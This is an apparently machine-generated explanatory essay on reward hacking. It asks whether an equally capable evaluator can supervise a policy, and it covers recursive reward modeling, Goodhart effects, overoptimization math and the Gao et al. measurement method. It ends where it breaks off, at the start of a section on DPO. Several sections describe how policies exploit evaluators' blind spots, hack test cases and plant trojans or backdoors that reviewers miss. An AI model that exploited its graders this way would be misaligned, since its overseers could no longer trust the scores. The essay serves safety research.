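# When a Trained Policy Exploits an Equally Capable Evaluator

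## The equal-capability claim and the objection to it

Developers do much of the training of large language models through reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an output, an evaluator scores it, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely. This works only as well as the scores. The rules of chess determine the score of a game, but no rules can score an essay, a research plan or a large piece of software, so developers use a person or another model instead. As models take on work that few people can check, the natural candidate for evaluator is a model about as capable as the one in training. Whether its scores are good enough to train on is disputed.

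The *policy* is the model being trained, and the *evaluator* is whatever scores its outputs. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard recipe for chat assistants, people compare samples from the policy, and a *reward model* learns from their preferences to predict how good an output is. The policy then trains on these predictions, which cost far less than human judgments. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained this way, used about 50,000 human comparisons for 300,000 training episodes, according to Jan Leike's *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). An *LLM judge* is a language model prompted or fine-tuned to grade outputs. Leike's *Alignment is not solved* (2026) describes how Anthropic uses one in safety testing, where one agent tries to provoke the model under test into misbehaving and a separate judge scores the transcript.

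Scores can also steer outputs without training. In *best-of-n sampling*, a developer draws n outputs from the policy and keeps the one the evaluator scores highest. Training and best-of-n sampling both apply *optimization pressure*, meaning training or selection that raises the evaluator's score. A longer training run or a larger n applies more pressure.

In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a February 2023 talk, Leike described a language model that writes an entire code base and another that points out possible bugs to the person judging the code. If the reviewer is a copy of the writer, the two have *equal capability*, meaning that the evaluator does the task as well as the policy does, measured before either has trained against the other. The writer and reviewer start with the same parameters, but after a few thousand updates on the reviewer's scores, the writer is a different model. How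 it has changed depends on what the reviewer scored well, rightly or wrongly.

### Recursive reward modeling

The case for letting a model supervise its equal builds on a scheme that Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed at DeepMind in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. They started from plain reward modeling, which trains a reward model on a user's feedback and then uses it to train an agent (their word for the policy). This fails when the user cannot judge the result, as with machine code, a large corporate network, or a new gene whose effects on an ecosystem appear late.

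Their remedy is to repeat the procedure, with each agent helping the user judge the next. In step 1 the user trains an agent A₁ on tasks that the user can judge alone. In step k the user judges agent Aₖ with the help of agent Aₖ₋₁, which might summarize long material, supply background or solve a sub-problem the user assigns. If agent Aₖ writes a fantasy novel, the assistant would extract the plot, check the grammar and summarize how the characters develop, and the user would grade the novel using those notes.

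The scheme does not require an assistant stronger than the agent it helps to judge. Leike and colleagues thought that in practice one might train the agents jointly, and that they might even be copies of one agent playing different roles in an adversarial game. They explicitly assumed that for many tasks "evaluation of outcomes is easier than producing the correct behavior", and they required the assistant's task to be simpler and narrower than the agent's. So the equal-capability claim is a claim about tasks. The writer and reviewer are equally able, but the reviewer should do its job better because that job is easier.

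If φ(x) means that the user judges behavior x to be good, then plain reward modeling resembles the logical formula ∃x φ(x), where the agent searches for an x and the user checks it. With an assistant, the formula becomes ∃x ∀y φ(x, y), where the agent proposes x, the assistant responds with y, and the user judges the pair. In the code example, x is a program, y is a bug report, and φ(x, y) means that the report fails to expose a bug in the program. The program is sound if φ(x, y) holds for every y. Each further assistant adds another alternation of quantifiers, which makes the class of problem harder.

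The claim depends on the quantifier ∀y, which describes a reviewer that produces a damning report whenever one exists. An actual reviewer produces a handful of reports and stops. Leike attached the same condition in his talk, saying that judging the code base with the reviewer's help is easier than writing it if the reviewer is perfect at finding the bugs. But a training process rewards the writer whenever the reviewer finds no bug, even if the program still has bugs.

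Leike and colleagues acknowledged other gaps in their 2018 proposal. The user has to break the evaluation into parts that together cover everything, because an agent may push any neglected aspect in an arbitrary direction. They also did not know whether errors accumulate, so that small mistakes by Aₖ₋₁ cause larger ones in the training of Aₖ, or whether ensembles and agents that look for mistakes could reduce them. If the errors were bounded and the reward models yielded aligned agents at each step, the whole hierarchy could be trusted by induction. Leike and colleagues left the bound as an open question.

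### Evaluation is easier than generation

By December 2022 Leike, then at OpenAI, had based an argument on the assumption. If evaluation is easier than generation, he wrote, "assisted humans have an advantage over similarly smart AI generators", and developers can keep producing training signals for increasingly hard tasks. He thought this had to scale only far enough to supervise AI systems that do alignment research, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend, and he did not expect it to scale forever.

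His examples of checking being easier than producing came from many fields. Most computer scientists believe that NP is larger than P, which would mean that some problems have solutions a computer can check quickly but cannot find quickly. Spectators can tell who is winning a game they could not play, and buyers can compare smartphones they could not build. The NP case is the cleanest, but it is also the least like code review, because a checker for an NP problem is exact and never accepts a wrong answer. "Easier" in this argument means taking less work, which Leike and colleagues had described as labor, effort or the number of insights. A check that takes little work can still have errors, and the objection to equal capability is about those errors.

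The peer-review figures are closer to the case at hand. Writing a paper for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, takes more than 1,000 hours by Leike's estimate, and reviewing it takes about 12 (four reviews of three hours each). Yet committees agreed on acceptance or rejection 77% of the time, and on accepting the top-rated papers 94% of the time. The small reviewing effort evidently produces real signal, but it is harder to say how much. If committees accept about a quarter of submissions, two committees that decided at random would agree a little over 62% of the time, and two committees can agree and both be wrong. A policy in training also gets thousands of attempts at the same evaluator, with a score after each one, while researchers submitting to NeurIPS had no such opportunity with their committees.

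Leike himself listed exceptions. Writing one's own signature is easier than telling whether a given squiggle is genuine, and encrypting a picture of a dog is easier than recognizing one in encrypted form. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* also compares how hard tasks are to do and to check, and it puts some in the middle. Following someone else's data-processing code and confirming that it works can take as long as writing it, but a good set of test cases makes checking quick. Code review can therefore be easier or harder than writing the code, depending on whether tests exist and whether the reviewer may run the program. Leike left this question open in 2022. If the code might contain a trojan, nobody can safely run it to check, and rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding the hidden flaw.

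Jan Leike gave another reason for confidence, specific to copies, in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, a 2023 podcast interview with Filan. If a model plants a trojan in a program, the information that the trojan is there must be somewhere in the model, and a copy has the same information. To test whether the copy would report it, a developer fine-tunes one version of the model to tell sound programs from flawed ones, asks another version to write a critique, and compares how often each catches the flaw. The difference is called the discriminator-critique gap. If it is small, the model will mostly report the flaws it can detect. OpenAI had measured a gap that Leike called surprisingly small, though it did not shrink as models grew.

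This argument covers flaws that the writer plants, but not flaws that neither copy can recognize. Training on the reviewer's scores selects for flaws that the reviewer misses, because only the flaws it reports lower the score. A copy of the writer is likely to miss much of what the writer misses. In the interview, Filan raised a related worry that a person and an assistant might settle into critiques that merely sound good and get better at producing them with every round. Leike agreed that the concern was valid and proposed measuring the effect, for instance by deliberately training a deceptive model and checking whether the oversight catches it.

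He acknowledged the same weak point in 2022, granting that adversarially constructed inputs may be "a lot harder to evaluate than non-adversarial ones", though perhaps still easier to evaluate than to generate. He pointed to the simple exploits that beat superhuman Go programs, and to a hypothetical AI system that plants a backdoor in another model by controlling only the random numbers used in that model's training. A human reviewer who did not know of that trick would find nothing wrong in the training code.

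Three years later Leike, by then at Anthropic and more optimistic about alignment overall, still had no confirmation of the claim where it matters most, on hard tasks without a crisp criterion of success. He reported little progress on these tasks, although his team had spent a good part of 2025 on scalable oversight, techniques that use AI to help people judge difficult work. The team did not know why, but its best guess was that the fuzzy tasks for which it had labels do not benefit from reasoning. If so, the experiments provide little evidence for or against the principle.

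### The objection

The objection requires neither a cleverer policy nor any bad intent in it.

1. Training shifts the policy toward whatever scores well, and the update is the same for a deserved high score and an undeserved one.
2. Every evaluator systematically overrates some kind of output. Such a kind is a *blind spot*.
3. Outputs in a blind spot can be easier for the policy to produce than good outputs.
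4. Training therefore moves the policy's outputs into the blind spot, and the evaluator's accuracy on ordinary outputs overstates its accuracy on the outputs of the trained policy.

Raising the score in this way, instead of by doing better work, is *reward hacking*. None of the premises depends on how capable the policy is relative to the evaluator. Equal capability helps only if it removes the evaluator's blind spots or keeps the policy from reaching them, and a test on ordinary outputs does not show that it does either.

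As a hypothetical example, suppose that one in a hundred of the untrained writer's programs has a flaw that makes the reviewer score it above every program without the flaw, and that the reviewer ranks all other programs correctly. A test on ordinary programs would put the reviewer's error rate at about 1%. Best-of-n sampling draws n programs and keeps the one the reviewer scores highest, so it picks a flawed program whenever at least one draw has the flaw. The chance of this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, for n = 100, and above 99% for n = 500. Selection alone makes the rare error the usual result, since neither model has changed.

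It is hard to dispute that every present-day evaluator overrates something. When FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, published *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), it knew of no machine-learning system for a non-trivial problem that had ever withstood a well-resourced attack. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) still lists adversarial robustness, the ability to withstand inputs designed to cause errors, among the challenges the field has not fully solved.

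How easily a policy will find an evaluator's blind spot is much less certain, and most of the disagreement is about this. A determined attacker can find inputs that a policy in training would never stumble on, so the existence of an exploit does not show that training will reach it. If the policy often does the task well, good work may be the easier way to a high score. If it rarely succeeds, a shortcut that always scores well has the advantage. Leike's remark in *Alignment is not solved* that Claude Sonnet 3.7 "loves hacking test cases" fits this pattern, since special-casing the tests takes less work than solving the problem.

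### Ability and incentive

FAR.AI's March 2023 essay applies the objection more broadly. It calls the model that will eventually act in the world the "main system" and any model that assists in training or checking it a "helper," a term that covers both evaluators and tools that only inspect the finished model. The risk depends on the main system's ability and incentive to exploit the helper. Its ability grows with its computing resources and with what it has learned about the helper, from a rough idea of the method up to full access to the weights. Its incentive is greatest when training maximizes the helper's output. FAR.AI rated five families of methods on both ability and incentive.

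| Method | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive to exploit it | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward model (such as RLHF) | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight (such as recursive reward modeling) | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation learning | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Imitative iterated distillation and amplification | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing tools | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

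FAR.AI labels these ratings subjective, and no experiment supports the individual cells, but the reasoning is still informative. Imitation scores well because the model only has to match demonstrations and gains nothing by fooling anyone, but it reaches only about human performance, which is why developers turn to evaluators. FAR.AI rates recursive reward modeling no higher than plain RLHF because, in its view, the assistant guards against outputs that trick the person but not outputs that trick both the person and the assistant. Fresh human feedback during training can correct some of this if people spot the exploit and respond in time.

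The table's row on iterated distillation and amplification covers a method in which a model that has learned by imitation answers harder questions by putting sub-questions to copies of itself, and a new model learns from the result. FAR.AI rated the ability to exploit as high because a model probably has inside knowledge of its own weaknesses, but rated the overall risk as medium because the method rewards questions that the copies can answer well. A writer that trains on the scores of its own copy has the same inside knowledge and also the high incentive to exploit that comes with RLHF. The table has no row for that combination, but by FAR.AI's reasoning it would be at least as risky as the methods in the worst rows.

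Inside knowledge may not be necessary. FAR.AI observed that the "adversary" might be a fairly stupid optimization process such as stochastic gradient descent, the rule that updates the policy's parameters a little after each batch of scores. Gradient descent can exploit the reviewer without a theory of how the reviewer works, as long as some outputs score too well and training repeats enough times to make them common. Comparing the capability of writer and reviewer therefore leaves out the training process.

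### What a developer has to decide

A developer whose evaluator is as capable as the policy has to decide whether the evaluator's scores will still track quality after a given amount of optimization pressure from that policy. The capability test comes first because it takes few resources and establishes the starting point. The developer then examines which of the evaluator's errors the policy's outputs already trigger occasionally, since training can find those, and how much pressure the evaluator can take before true quality starts to fall. A direct search for blind spots belongs before the full training run, while they are still easy to fix. If the search finds any, the developer can look for a more capable evaluator, retrain the current one on the policy's new outputs as training proceeds, or train the policy and evaluator against each other.

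Each of these checks compares the evaluator's scores with *trusted labels*, which are judgments of quality that do not come from the evaluator. The developer has to identify a source for those labels before starting, and the source is far from obvious for a code base that nobody on the team can judge unaided.

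## How training finds an evaluator's errors

Every score combines the quality of the output with the evaluator's error. Best-of-n sampling keeps the output with the highest score, which may be high because the output is good or because the evaluator overrated it. The selected outputs therefore tend to be better than average, but also to have larger errors in their favor. Selecting by a noisy score has this effect whatever the policy knows or intends.

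### Selection against noise

Suppose the true quality of the policy's outputs is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and the evaluator adds an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and variance 0.25. Scores then have a variance of 1.25 and a standard deviation of about 1.118. The best of 16 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest-scoring of 16 outputs scores about 1.97 on average. Its true quality averages only about 1.58. The other 0.39 is evaluator error, which averages 0 across all outputs but is positive on average in the selected one.

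*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the general rule. When quality Q and error E are independent and normal with mean zero, an output that scores s has an expected quality of s × Var(Q) / (Var(Q) + Var(E)). In the example that is 0.8s, so on average 80% of any gain in score is real, however high the score goes. If this were the evaluator's only fault, more optimization pressure would always improve the outputs, though by less than the rise in score. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of agents, treats this as seemingly the easiest form of the problem to beat, since Bayes' rule corrects for it. In the example, the correction multiplies every score by 0.8, which gives the developer an unbiased estimate of quality but doesn't change the ranking or the chosen output.

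### A rare blind spot

Now suppose the evaluator has a blind spot. One output in 10,000 is of a kind that the evaluator scores at +6 although its true quality is 0, so choosing it is no better than drawing an output at random. Only about one ordinary output in 25 million scores that high.

The blind spot barely changes the result of an accuracy test. Without it, the evaluator picks the better of two random outputs 85.2% of the time, and adding it lowers that by less than 0.02 percentage points. A test on 1,000 outputs has about a 90% chance of containing no example of it. The blind spot has a much larger effect on selection.

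| Outputs drawn (n) | Chance of drawing the blind spot | Average score of the winner | Average true quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.16% | 1.98 | 1.58 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 2.84 | 2.22 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 3.85 | 2.62 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 5.38 | 1.27 |
| 100,000 | Above 99.9% | 6.00 | 0.02 |

With 10,000 draws, at least one hits the blind spot 63% of the time, and that draw almost always gets the highest score. The winner is then worse on average than the best of 16, although its score is nearly three times as high. This is *overoptimization*, in which further optimization raises the score while true quality falls. A developer who tracked only the score would see improvement in every row of the table.

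The same arithmetic explains why a low test error does not guarantee a good policy. On the starting policy's outputs, the blind spot adds 6 × 1/10,000 = 0.0006 to the evaluator's average error. If the trained policy produced only outputs in the blind spot, the average error would be 6, or 10,000 times that amount. In general, training can multiply the average error by as much as it multiplies the frequency of any single output. A test result therefore applies to the trained policy only to the extent that it still resembles the policy that produced the test outputs.

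### From selection to training

Best-of-n sampling doesn't change the policy, so a one-in-10,000 output is just as rare in the next batch, whereas reinforcement learning makes a rewarded output more frequent. RLHF usually limits this increase by penalizing *KL divergence*, a measure, in nats, of how far the trained policy has moved from its starting point. Training maximizes the policy's average score minus β times the KL divergence, so a smaller β allows more movement. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) uses the known solution to this problem, in which the new frequency of each output is its old frequency times e^(score/β), rescaled so that the frequencies sum to one.

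In the example, 2% of the trained policy's outputs fall in the blind spot at β = 1, 57% at β = 1/2 and 96% at β = 1/3. Average true quality at those settings is 0.98, 0.86 and 0.12, compared with 1, 2 and 3 if there were no blind spot.

Actual training learns from samples, so it does not jump to this solution. A batch of 16 outputs will almost never include one that exploits the blind spot. But if one output in 10,000 does, for example, the policy would produce about 25 of them over 250,000 training episodes even if their frequency never rose, and each reward makes the next one more likely. Gao and colleagues describe best-of-n as searching close to the initial policy, while each step of reinforcement learning modifies the policy from the previous step.

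The updates also change parameters that all outputs share, so rewarding one output makes similar ones more likely. Training can then reach an evaluator's blind spot through intermediate outputs that each score slightly too high. For example, if a code reviewer slightly favors longer explanations, the writer can end up producing ten-page explanations of trivial changes, even if it never wrote one before training. A developer who measures how often a flaw appears in the starting policy may therefore underestimate the danger.

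### The four Goodhart effects

The general principle is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart and usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind it.

*Regressional* Goodhart is the noise example, where selecting for any imperfect measure also selects for the difference between the measure and the goal.

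*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selection moves into a region where the old relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. This can happen because a simplified model that fitted ordinary cases fails elsewhere, or because the relationship itself changes, as when a wind gauge reads too low at speeds above those it was designed for. The +6 blind spot is an example of extremal Goodhart. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model that learns from its training data that longer answers are better and keeps rewarding length after longer answers stop being better. They attribute most of the decline in quality in their experiments to this mechanism, because regressional Goodhart alone cannot make quality fall as the score rises.

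*Causal* Goodhart requires an intervention. Suppose well-informed answers tend to be long because they have more to report. Picking the longest of several existing answers would still tend to yield an informative one, but training the policy to write longer answers would not make them more informative, because length doesn't cause quality. Reinforcement learning can produce this failure because it changes the process that generates outputs, while best-of-n sampling only selects among existing ones.

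*Adversarial* Goodhart requires another agent with its own goals, which may cause any of the other effects in response to the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant include the possibly apocryphal story of colonial authorities in India who paid for dead cobras. People then began to breed cobras.

Blind selection is therefore enough to produce the regressional and extremal effects, and blind training is enough to produce the causal effect as well. Only the adversarial effect, as it applies to a language model, needs a policy that models its grader. Gao and colleagues did not expect to see this effect in 2022 because they thought their models were too weak for adversarial strategies, and they warned that their results might not hold once models became strong enough.

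### Blind search and deliberate exploitation

A single output rarely shows which process produced it. A program that passes the tests by recognizing the test inputs may come from a policy that found the trick by chance and was rewarded for it, or from one that worked out what the tests would check. Reasoning about the grader can make such outputs much more frequent, even before any selection takes place, because the policy can aim for them instead of producing them by chance. If this reasoning raised the frequency of outputs that exploit a blind spot from one in 10,000 to one in 100, best-of-16 sampling would include at least one of them 15% of the time instead of 0.16%.

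METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found AI agents trying to learn how to exploit the system that scored them, according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026).

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), makes a similar distinction. At one level, training amplifies surface features, such as length or deference, that correlate with high scores. At a higher level, the policy treats the evaluator as an object it can manipulate. Wang and colleagues argue that policies progress from the first level to the second as they become more capable, and that a model that has learned to treat the evaluator as separate from the task may do the same on new tasks. This progression is part of a hypothesis they propose to unify the literature, so it carries less weight than the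 distinction itself.

Blind search can lead even a weak policy to exploit a strong evaluator. Equal capability matters more for deliberate exploitation, where a policy that is a copy of its evaluator is helped by inside knowledge of it.

### What the theorems assume

Mathematical results on imperfect scores specify the conditions for failure more exactly. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world where value depends on several attributes, the score covers only some of them, and limited resources force trade-offs. Its example is a recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Value is the sum of these four attributes, whose squares can add up to at most 100, but the score counts only revenue and engagement quality.

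In an illustrative example, revenue and engagement start at 3 each and diversity and well-being at 6.4 each, for a total value of 18.8. The score rises throughout as the optimizer moves resources toward revenue and engagement, the attributes it counts. The total value first rises to 20, when all four attributes equal 5. It then falls to 14.1, when revenue and engagement reach 7.07 and the other two reach zero (assuming that they can go no lower).

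Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. They also prove that value eventually falls below any given level if pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it impossible or undesirable, and if at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. The result holds for every optimizer that fully maximizes a fixed score, so it does not require a clever policy. It does require a trade-off between scored and omitted attributes. For example, a reviewer that ignores security does no harm through this mechanism while the writer can still improve its code in every respect at once. The harm begins when further gains in readability or speed come at the expense of security.

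Kwa and colleagues find that how well the KL penalty protects against an evaluator's occasional enormous errors depends on the *tail* of the error distribution, meaning how quickly extreme errors become rare. A tail is heavy if their probability shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t³. A policy could raise the frequency of outputs with errors above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in a hundred, which would raise the average score by at least 10 with a KL divergence of about 0.15 nats. If it instead produced outputs with errors above 100,000 once in 10,000 times, the average score would also rise by at least 10, but the KL divergence would be only about 0.002 nats. The other 99.99% of its outputs would be the same quality as before. In the limit, the average score can grow without bound while quality stays at its starting level. They call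 this catastrophic Goodhart.

For light-tailed errors they prove nearly the reverse. If the error is also independent of quality, and quality has no upper bound, weakening the KL penalty raises quality without limit. A simpler model in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) has a similar split. Normally distributed errors produce only a very weak Goodhart effect, but when errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, quality falls as the score rises among the top-scoring outputs.

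Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the evaluator is unbiased at every level of quality. Quality has a standard normal distribution, and the evaluator scores very good and very bad outputs exactly right. On middling outputs, with quality between −1 and 1, it adds noise with a variance of 4. Among outputs that score above 5, the middling ones outnumber those whose quality is actually above 5 by more than 10,000 to one, so hard selection returns middling outputs. The paper says their average quality approaches 0 as selection gets harder. It should approach 1, the top of the middling range, but either way selection stops helping. A code reviewer could plausibly have this fault if it judges clean programs accurately and confusing ones erratically.

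A third result, from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), concerns what a policy or developer can learn from the scores alone. In one example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower gives it maximum reward. Perhaps water has short-circuited the sensor, or perhaps showers really are that valuable and the reward for baking cakes is faulty. The robot's observations would be the same in either case. Everitt and colleagues prove that if any true reward and any corruption are possible, every policy has a worst case at least half as bad as that of the worst policy. That assumption is far too broad for a real evaluator, but they report that agents that reason explicitly about possible corruption can still do almost as badly as possible when only a limited number of states are corrupt. Collecting more scores from the same evaluator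 therefore does not expose its blind spot, so the developer needs information from another source, which trusted labels are meant to provide.

### When the argument fails

If the evaluator's errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, selection wastes some effort on noise but never becomes harmful. Kwa and colleagues tested the tails of two open reward models, one small and one medium-sized. They scored 30,000 random strings with each model, and used the medium-sized one to score 16,000 strings written by a chat model. The scores of the chat model's strings looked approximately normal, which suggests light-tailed error. This is weak reassurance, because Gao and colleagues had already measured overoptimization in reward models. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors depend on quality, though they allow that OpenAI's models might have heavier tails than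 the ones they tested.

Light optimization pressure is a more dependable protection. In the blind-spot example, taking the best of 16 samples loses almost no quality. *Embedded Agency* argues more generally that typical outputs avoid extremal Goodhart and that optimizing too hard leaves the typical range. How much pressure is safe depends on the evaluator, so a developer has to measure it.

A ceiling on scores also helps under some conditions. If the evaluator's top mark in the example were 3, about 36 of every 10,000 ordinary outputs would earn it, along with the one from the blind spot. Picking at random among these outputs would return the one from the blind spot less than 3% of the time. Everitt and colleagues similarly found that choosing at random among high-reward options, instead of taking the maximum, makes an agent more robust when good high-reward states greatly outnumber corrupt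 ones. A ceiling protects least when the policy seldom does the task well, because the policy then earns few deserved top marks. But ceilings can distort the objective. Kwa and colleagues note that a stock-trading agent with clipped rewards has no incentive to consider huge gains or losses.

Blind training cannot exploit an error if the policy never produces the overrated output or anything that leads toward it. Kwa and colleagues searched automatically for strings that the medium-sized reward model overrated. The best string they found was so improbable under the chat model that producing it 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of about 13 nats from that model, and would have raised the average score by less than 0.03. By the same calculation, producing the one-in-10,000 blind spot 1% of the time requires less than 0.05 nats. Improbability protects the evaluator less against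 a policy that reasons about its grader, because such a policy can write outputs that its starting version would almost never have produced.

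## Measuring how much optimization an evaluator can take

To measure how much optimization an evaluator can withstand, a developer needs a second score that the policy does not train on. The measurement has five steps.

1. Choose a trusted score, the *gold reward*, to stand for true quality. In most experiments a large reward model supplies it. In some tasks the outcome itself can serve, such as whether an agent completed its assignment.
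2. Label pairs of the policy's outputs with the gold score and train the evaluator on those labels. The trained evaluator's score is the *proxy reward*.
3. Optimize the policy on the proxy reward alone.
4. At regular checkpoints, score a fresh batch of outputs both ways and record how far the policy has moved from its starting point.
5. Plot both scores against that distance and find where the gold reward peaks.

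The distance at the peak is the most pressure worth applying for that policy, evaluator and training method. A developer can skip step 2 if the evaluator is an LLM judge that needs no training.

### KL divergence

The usual measure of distance between the starting policy and the trained policy is KL divergence. Let π₀(y) be the probability that the starting policy writes output y in response to a prompt, and π(y) the probability that the trained policy writes it. The divergence, measured in nats, is the average of ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the trained policy's outputs, which developers then average over prompts. If training makes the policy always write an output it used to write 1% of the time, the divergence is ln 100, or 4.6 nats.

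Developers can bound the divergence of best-of-n sampling without measuring it. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) gives an upper bound of ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.8 nats for best-of-16, 5.9 for best-of-1,000 and 10.0 for best-of-60,000. The actual divergence can be lower. For example, a policy that writes the same answer every time has a divergence of zero however many samples the developer draws.

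### The 2022 experiment

Gao and colleagues ran the first systematic version of this measurement. Fitting a curve takes many measurements of small differences, which would have made human labels too expensive, so they replaced people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, trained for InstructGPT. A policy wrote pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the answer the gold model scored higher counted as preferred. They held out 10,000 of the resulting 100,000 synthetic comparisons for testing and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimized a policy of 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using best-of-n and, separately, proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for language models.

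With both methods, the gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12-million-parameter proxy, the answer that scored highest on the proxy out of 10 was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The top answer out of 100 was a sentence about a tornado, which scored 0.90 on the proxy and −0.34 on gold. The top answer out of 30,000 was about a pothole, and its gold score was 0.55, higher than the sponge's. Gold scores on single prompts are this erratic, and the smooth rise and fall appears only in averages over many prompts.

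Two formulas fit the average gold score R as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence. R is measured in standard deviations of the gold score and is 0 for the starting policy.

- For best-of-n sampling, R = d(a − b·d).
- For reinforcement learning, R = d(a − b·ln d).

The constants a and b depend on the evaluator and the method. Roughly, a sets how fast quality rises at first, and b sets how fast the evaluator's errors reduce the gain. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data only up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. The formula accurately predicted the new results, which is better evidence for it than a good fit to the old data. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it cannot hold for very small movements. Gao and colleagues found no satisfactory formula for the proxy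 score, so a developer cannot rely on the shape of the proxy curve to locate where quality peaks.

### Reading the curve

Suppose a developer fits the reinforcement learning formula and gets the illustrative values a = 1 and b = 0.5. The slope of the curve is a − b − b·ln d, which reaches zero at d = e^(a/b − 1). The gold score therefore peaks at d = 2.72, a KL divergence of 7.4 nats, where it equals b·d = 1.36. It falls back to zero at d = e^(a/b) = 7.39.

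| KL divergence (nats) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.31 |
| 7.4 | 2.72 | 1.36 |
| 16 | 4 | 1.23 |
| 25 | 5 | 0.98 |
| 36 | 6 | 0.62 |
| 54.6 | 7.39 | 0 |

Beyond 54.6 nats, the trained policy would be worse than the untrained one. The curve is flat near its peak, so a developer who stops at 4 nats still gets 96% of the best achievable gain. Overshooting can eventually erase the entire gain, so stopping early is the sensible choice under uncertainty.

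The estimated peak is usually quite uncertain because it depends exponentially on a/b. If b were 0.4 instead of 0.5, the peak would move from 7.4 to 20 nats, and if b were 0.6, it would move to 3.8. A 20% error in one fitted constant therefore changes the recommended budget by a factor of roughly two to three, and a budget measured on a different evaluator is little better than a guess.

The number of trusted labels also limits how small a decline the developer can detect. With 1,000 gold-scored outputs per checkpoint and a standard deviation of 1 in their scores, the drop from 1.36 at 7.4 nats to 1.23 at 16 nats is about three standard errors. With 100 outputs per checkpoint, it is less than one standard error, and the developer would probably not notice the decline until it was much larger.

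### What moves the peak

In the reinforcement learning runs, *a* hardly changed with proxy size, while *b* fell smoothly as the proxy grew, so larger proxies had later and higher peaks.

More comparisons also raised the gold score and reduced overoptimization, although Gao and colleagues found no pattern as clear as the one for proxy size. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did barely better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times did not improve the gold score, but training on four times as many distinct comparisons improved it substantially. Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that two proxies with the same loss on held-out comparisons withstand optimization equally well, whether they reached that loss through more parameters or more data.

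Later work gives little support to the idea that a developer could replace the whole measurement with an accuracy test. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained LLM judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on the preferences of a 32-billion-parameter gold judge of short stories, and then trained policies on the judges' verdicts. When they saved one judge at several stages of its training, the version that agreed with the gold judge on 79.2% of held-out pairs produced a better policy than the version that agreed on 82.3%. Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict were more accurate at every size than judges that gave only the verdict, yet the verdict-only judges led to higher peak policy performance in seven of eight matched runs. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so the comparison doesn't show that reasoning is the cause.

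Eisenstein and colleagues found something similar. They trained 25 reward models per task and size, all with nearly the same accuracy on ordinary outputs. Two models that differed only in their random seeds for pretraining and fine-tuning chose different best outputs from the same set of 16 more than half the time, on both tasks where the researchers compared them. Accuracy on ordinary outputs was therefore not enough to predict which outputs each model would overrate.

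Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started out better and gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same too. This suggests that the KL divergence a policy can safely reach depends mostly on the evaluator. But they tested only two sizes, and Raychev and colleagues found that under a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, an 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at about step 130 and a 4-billion-parameter one at about step 320. The results need not conflict, because the larger policy could reach the same divergence in fewer steps. Still, a developer who measures optimization in steps may need to stop a larger policy much earlier.

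Several later experiments happen to use a policy and evaluator of the same size. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) used 1.3 billion parameters for both and a gold model with 6.7 billion, and the gold score rose and then fell as before. When Raychev and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on a reasoning judge of the same size, the policy's gold Elo rating, which is calculated from pairwise contests, rose to 803 and then fell to 501 by the end of the run. Equal size is only a rough stand-in for equal capability, since a reward model may have learned its task from far fewer examples than the policy did. Still, there is no sign in these runs that matching the evaluator to the policy prevents overoptimization.

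### Training without a separate evaluator

*Direct alignment* methods train the policy on the comparisons themselves, without a reward model, by making the preferred output more probable relative to the rejected one. The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO). One might hope that removing the reward model also prevents over-optimization.

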